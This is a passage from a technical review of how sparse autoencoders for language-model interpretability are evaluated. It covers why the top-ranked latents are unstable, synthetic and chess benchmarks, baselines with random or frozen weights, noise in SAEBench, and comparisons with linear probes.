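Many public dictionaries avoid most of the problem because of how their developers prepare or select activations. For Llama Scope, the first Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, error outside the first component was typically 2–5% higher than the reported error. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice as high. For the Qwen Scope autoencoders, it was about 99 times as high on all tokens. It was only 3% higher in the early and middle layers after the researchers left out the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, which the developers had also excluded from training.

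### Keeping one direction from dominating

The most direct remedy is to subtract the first principal component from each activation, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also frees capacity, because the standard autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active latents on tiles and similar directions for tokens with massive activations. Error outside the component fell by 34% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models.

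Several other changes also help:

- **Filtering the ranking:** With an existing dictionary, researchers can leave out latents whose squared cosine similarity with the component is at least 0.01. This removes less than 4% of live latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 reappear.
- **Ignoring the first token:** Measuring importance only on later tokens raised the top-50 share in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. This won't work for every model, since in Qwen the component still holds 99.7% of the variance after the first token is excluded.
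- **Adding an L1 penalty to TopK:** In the example above, the two tilted latents have a total value of 200 and the single aligned one has 100, so the penalty favours alignment. In GPT-2 the top-50 share rose from 6% to 95% with almost no change in L0 or error. The strength needs care, because in a separate set of GPT-2 runs with the same listed strength, the latents almost stopped firing.

Removing the component did not make the whole dictionary stable. Between 44% and 68% of all latents reappeared, about the same as before.

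The corrected rankings seem to find more useful latents. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they filtered the ranking, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, where the original ranking was already reliable, it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

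The problem did not occur in either Gemma 2 model, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents reappeared, or in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the component holds only 11% of the variance and 96% reappeared. With ordinary ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, 95–100% of the top 50 reappeared in all eight models in that comparison, including those with the largest massive activations.

### Good on the whole, unreliable at the top

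Lim and colleagues found that latents with larger reconstruction contributions are more likely to reappear, while Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents are the least likely to do so. Both findings can be true, because an AUROC covers the whole dictionary and the top 50 latents barely affect it.

Suppose a dictionary has 5,000 stable latents and 1,500 unstable ones, and contribution has an AUROC of 0.80. Moving 50 typical unstable latents to the very top of the ranking would leave no stable latents in the top 50. The AUROC would fall only to about 0.77, because those 50 are just one in 30 of the unstable latents.

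The sharing rates at different depths of the importance ranking show this pattern:

| Latents | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 10% | 20% | 98% |
| Top 50 | 6% | 6% | 92% |
| Top 150 | 46% | 53% | 90% |
| Top 300 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Whole dictionary | 47% | 63% | 58% |

Once the cutoff reaches the top 300 latents by importance, reproducible latents are overrepresented in all three models. Across the whole dictionary, importance correlates only weakly with reproducibility, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19.

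The two studies also used different measures. Lim and colleagues measured squared error, while Delisle and Tan's main rankings use next-token loss. But the top latents can also fail to reappear when ranked by squared error. Delisle and Tan ranked latents this way in crosscoders, which reconstruct two sets of activations from one shared set of latents. On Pythia-1.4B, only 2–4% of the top 50 reappeared, and removing the first principal component from both inputs raised this to 83–93%. The problem is milder in Pythia-70M, the source of Lim and colleagues' main results, where the top 50 reappeared about as often as the rest of the dictionary.

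Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents contribute little is harder to reconcile with tiles, because they studied GPT-2, one of the five models in which Delisle and Tan found the top of the ranking least reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders explained 89% of the variance, while Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoders explained 99.6% overall and 86% outside the first principal component. The gap between 89% and 99.6% suggests that massive activations had little weight in Gerasimov and colleagues' data, perhaps because of how they sampled tokens. Without massive activations, few of the unstable latents would be tiles.

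## Do autoencoders with good scores recover known features?

Retraining an autoencoder cannot show whether a latent matches a feature, because separate runs can produce the same wrong latent. A direct test needs activations whose features are known. Researchers can build such activations or take them from a model trained on a game whose state they can compute. They don't know the true features of a language model, so there they compare trained autoencoders with ones deliberately prevented from learning features. If a score measures learned features, the restricted autoencoders should do much worse on it.

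### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. That is 32 features per dimension, compared with about two in most earlier toy experiments. Each activation combined 20 features on average, with strengths close to 1. Every autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

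When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three, though it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none.

In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred on about three inputs in a million and the most common on about 6% of inputs. All four designs each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them frequent ones. The most common tenth of the features accounted for about 63% of all occurrences and the rarer half for less than 1%, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance without learning most of the features.

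The team suggests that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The data also have an unusually large number of features, 3,200, for only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 20 features of strength 1 shift the dot product for any other feature by about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. On a typical input, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would by chance score above 1, the average score of a present feature. Even with the correct directions, simple dot products could not reliably pick out the right 20.

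This agrees with Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's result that such readings need on the order of k² log m dimensions, which here means thousands rather than 100. The poor recovery may therefore be due as much to the crowding as to the autoencoders, although TopK's success shows that the directions were learnable when features were equally common.

### Features with hierarchy and correlations

*SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, is less crowded and more structured. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 features are present at a time on average. By the same rough calculation, the disturbance is about a fifth of a typical feature's strength, so an absent feature would almost never look as strong as a present one.

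The software produces each activation in three steps:

1. Draw one random number per feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on how common the feature should be.
2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent, "dog", is present too, and two children of the same parent never occur together.
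3. Multiply each remaining feature's direction by a random strength, then add up the results and a fixed bias.

The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents because the researchers assume that dictionaries for language models are also smaller than the number of true features. To score each dictionary, they pair decoder directions with true features one to one and average the cosine similarity of the pairs. They also treat each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best and calculate its F1 score.

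Matryoshka autoencoders, whose directions matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction, also had the highest F1, with a peak of about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit, and had almost identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 or 25. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also fire more often when those features were absent. The architectures ranked in the same order when the researchers varied the correlations or deepened the hierarchy. When they made feature strengths vary much more widely, the older L1 design matched the true directions best, and they don't know why.

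Korznikov's team tested its own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different winner. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest learned directions:

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
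| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

*SynthSAEBench* did not include TopK, so the two papers conflict only over the Matryoshka design, which is best in one and worst in the other. The training methods differ, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an auxiliary loss made for Matryoshka autoencoders that leaves fewer latents dead. The papers also use different measures, since taking the closest match lets one latent count for several features. Neither paper shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

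Korznikov and colleagues take the table as further evidence that explained variance can be high when recovery is low, and the absolute values support this. But at k = 20, the four designs rank in the same order by explained variance as by recovery. Reconstruction error can therefore rank some sets of dictionaries correctly, but no one can tell which sets without knowing the true features.

### A model that plays chess

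Synthetic activations have the properties their designers chose, which a trained network's activations may lack. Chess lets researchers test autoencoders on a trained network, because a network trained on lists of moves has to keep track of the board, and researchers can compute the true position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes such a test by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), which uses two measures. Coverage measures how well single latents detect properties of the board, such as a knight on a particular square. Board reconstruction takes the latents that identify a property correctly at least 95% of the time and predicts that property whenever any of them fires.

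| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoders | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoders on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Unlike automated interpretability scores, these measures clearly distinguish a trained network from a random one, so the autoencoders did find information that the network had learned. The difference between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that several latents often share a property, each firing on only some of its occurrences. The probes show that nearly all the information was available in linear form, so the network's representation does not explain what the autoencoders missed.

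The dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, but the usual measures, which don't use the true position, did not show this difference.

A high board reconstruction score can also be misleading. In the network's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, the score was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess early in a game.

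### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Language models have no board to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues instead restricted what an autoencoder could learn. They trained three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** Each latent keeps a random decoder direction, and only the rest of the autoencoder trains.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
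- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder rows stay random, so training can change a latent's threshold and decoder direction but not the pattern it responds to.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from ordinary training, where a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of the training steps, compared with 86% at the end. At that early stage, most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

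The team trained all versions on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. These are the averages of three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
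| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, one edit replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still treats French as its language. A separate training step determines which latents to replace.

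The paper's main comparison uses the best handicapped version for each measure. The handicapped scores are 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single handicapped version matches all three scores. The frozen decoder has the best handicapped probing score but does badly at causal editing, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents score above 0.7 for interpretability.

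The abstract's claim that the handicapped versions "match" trained autoencoders is therefore too strong. Across all three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three runs per version, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons. Causal editing was uninformative outside layer 12 of Gemma, since every version scored around 0.5 on the other two layers.

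The gaps are still too small for these scores to prove that the directions are right. A dictionary with completely random directions should not score within 0.03 of a trained one on a test of whether single latents represent concepts. Korznikov's team suggests that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance.

### How random directions reconstruct activations

Explained variance shows the largest gaps, but even here random directions do better than one might expect. Suppose an activation in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, has no structure at all. Take the 160 best-fitting of 73,728 random directions, weight each by its dot product with the activation, and rescale the sum. If S is the sum of the 160 squared cosine similarities, the result explains a fraction

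S / (1 + S)

of the activation's squared length. Here S is about 0.69, which gives 41%. The same calculation for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, gives 30%.

With directions drawn uniformly at random, the frozen decoder explained 43% and 40% of the variance on the two Gemma layers and 27% on Llama, close to what the calculation predicts without any learning. The 57% in the table comes from random directions drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. An explained variance of 40% is therefore no evidence of learned features in these dictionaries. Full training reaches 85%, so it finds some structure, though not necessarily the true features.

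*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on satellite data, also uses frozen random decoders as a baseline, with 18 such training runs alongside 90 ordinary ones.

### How much the handicapped versions can still learn

A latent in the soft-frozen decoder can move a long way towards a feature, although it almost certainly can't align with it fully. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

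The encoder also trains freely in both decoder versions, and it alone determines when a latent fires. In a May 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent had the wrong one. The scores for probing and automated interpretability did not change, because these tests use only the latents' values. The score for causal editing, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A good interpretability score with a frozen decoder may therefore mean only that the encoder learned something.

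Chanin also tested a dictionary with random weights throughout, adjusting its threshold to give the same L0:

| Dictionary | Probing with five latents | Automated interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| All weights random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The tests do detect when a dictionary has learned nothing, although 0.74 could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result. The drop in causal editing is harder to interpret because a dictionary with random or shuffled weights cannot reconstruct activations, and feeding the model bad reconstructions could ruin the edits even if the latents matched features.

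*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly notes that the handicapped autoencoders keep some trained parts, which limits what a score proves about the directions themselves. It also cites a test by Makelov and colleagues in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. The researchers had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and checked whether editing a few latents could change the answer as intended. Because the test limits the number of edits, dictionaries do better if they concentrate the relevant information in a few latents.

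Researchers also compare autoencoders by removing one latent and measuring how much the model's predictions change. They usually remove it at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token differs between autoencoders. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, two of them soft-frozen. On average, only 13.9% of latents fired most strongly at the same token in both autoencoders of a pair. With the usual method, 7.6% of the variance in measured effects came from latents seeming to matter more in one autoencoder than in another. This fell to about zero when Noël measured all six at the same tokens.

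Korznikov's team says that its results are a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That reading is right, because a test that gives similar scores to learned and random directions can't show whether the learned ones are right or wrong.

Handicapped TopK autoencoders also did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma, and the team concludes that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setting. This doesn't follow, because if the tests can't show whether a dictionary has recovered features, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them on Gemma.

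### What SAEBench measures

Many of these scores come from SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built to compare designs under the same conditions. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. No design was best on every measure. With about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka autoencoders led on five of eight measures but not on reconstruction. Larger autoencoders had better reconstruction and interpretability scores in every design, but more absorption in every design except Matryoshka.

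Chanin's audit covers six tests of overall quality. To measure their noise, Chanin scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that would be reliable at the 95% level:

| Test | What it does | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Detects labelled properties from one latent, on 5 datasets | 0.035 |
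| sae-probes | Does the same on 113 datasets, with more careful fitting | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | Predicts from a description when a latent fires | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Changes one fact without changing others | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removes a bias from a classifier by deleting 10 latents | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Disrupts the classifier for one category but not others by deleting 50 latents | 0.083 |

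In spurious correlation removal, a classifier might learn to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor is male. Researchers then delete the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier improves on balanced data. Targeted probe perturbation uses classifiers for several professions and deletes the latents that matter most to one classifier. The autoencoder's average score on that test was only 0.094, so a difference would have to be nearly as large as the score to be reliable.

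The noise also affects the comparison with frozen autoencoders. The probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.035 needed to reliably distinguish two single scores. Averaging over three runs lowers that threshold, but the five-dataset test is still imprecise for a gap this small.

### Two tests that penalise training

Chanin next scored four quite different autoencoders at 28 points during training. A good measure should generally rise as an autoencoder trains. With 500 latents deleted, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell, so less-trained autoencoders scored higher. With the standard 10 deleted, spurious correlation removal still fell for two of the four.

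Both tests did badly against known features as well. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the *SynthSAEBench* data and checked whether each test ranked them by how well their directions matched the true features. A rank correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Test | Few latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.64 |
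| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | – |

"Few" means one latent for probing and 10 for the other two tests. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a simple attribute, so deleting 10 also removes nine unrelated ones. The audit recommends dropping both 10-latent tests.

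Sparse probing tracked the true features better but soon reached its ceiling. With 16 latents, accuracy was above 99% for almost every autoencoder, while the average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so they could not be checked this way.

The larger probing suite, sae-probes, was the most reliable overall, but it did poorly on the kind of small change that researchers usually want to evaluate. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and tested whether each measure could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation between runs. Only seven of 34 measures did so with confidence: the four based on reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes and one RAVEL score. For several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. The tests produced broadly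 similar rankings of the four very different autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but their rankings of the similar ones were hardly related, at 0.08.

Reconstruction error separated autoencoders more clearly than any other test, which is why researchers still find it attractive. But a lower error doesn't always mean that an autoencoder has recovered the features better. The error favours Matching Pursuit on synthetic data, and when L0 is too low it favours latents that mix features. The score from sae-probes is reliable but has a similar limit, because it stayed the same after Chanin gave every latent the wrong decoder direction.

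### Comparison with simple probes

If latents match the concepts a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the source of the 113 datasets in sae-probes. They compared classifiers trained on latents with ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression, trained directly on the model's activations. They chose conditions where a few meaningful units might help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

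The latents did worse than logistic regression on average in all four conditions, although they did better on some individual datasets. Adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve the results. Chanin notes that Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a safety-related detection task in 2025 and then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This is strong evidence against using latents as detectors when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about whether latents match features. On the *SynthSAEBench* data, where every feature is a fixed direction, logistic regression probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoders. A probe learns from labels for the one feature it has to detect, while an autoencoder has no labels and has to share a limited number of active latents among all the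 features present. A latent can therefore point in roughly the right direction and still be a worse detector than a probe. Probes also can't replace autoencoders for finding features that nobody has thought to label.

Newer designs have not closed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces an autoencoder that beat the existing ones on SAEBench's five probing datasets, at both layers and both levels of sparsity tested. On the 113 datasets, it was only marginally better.
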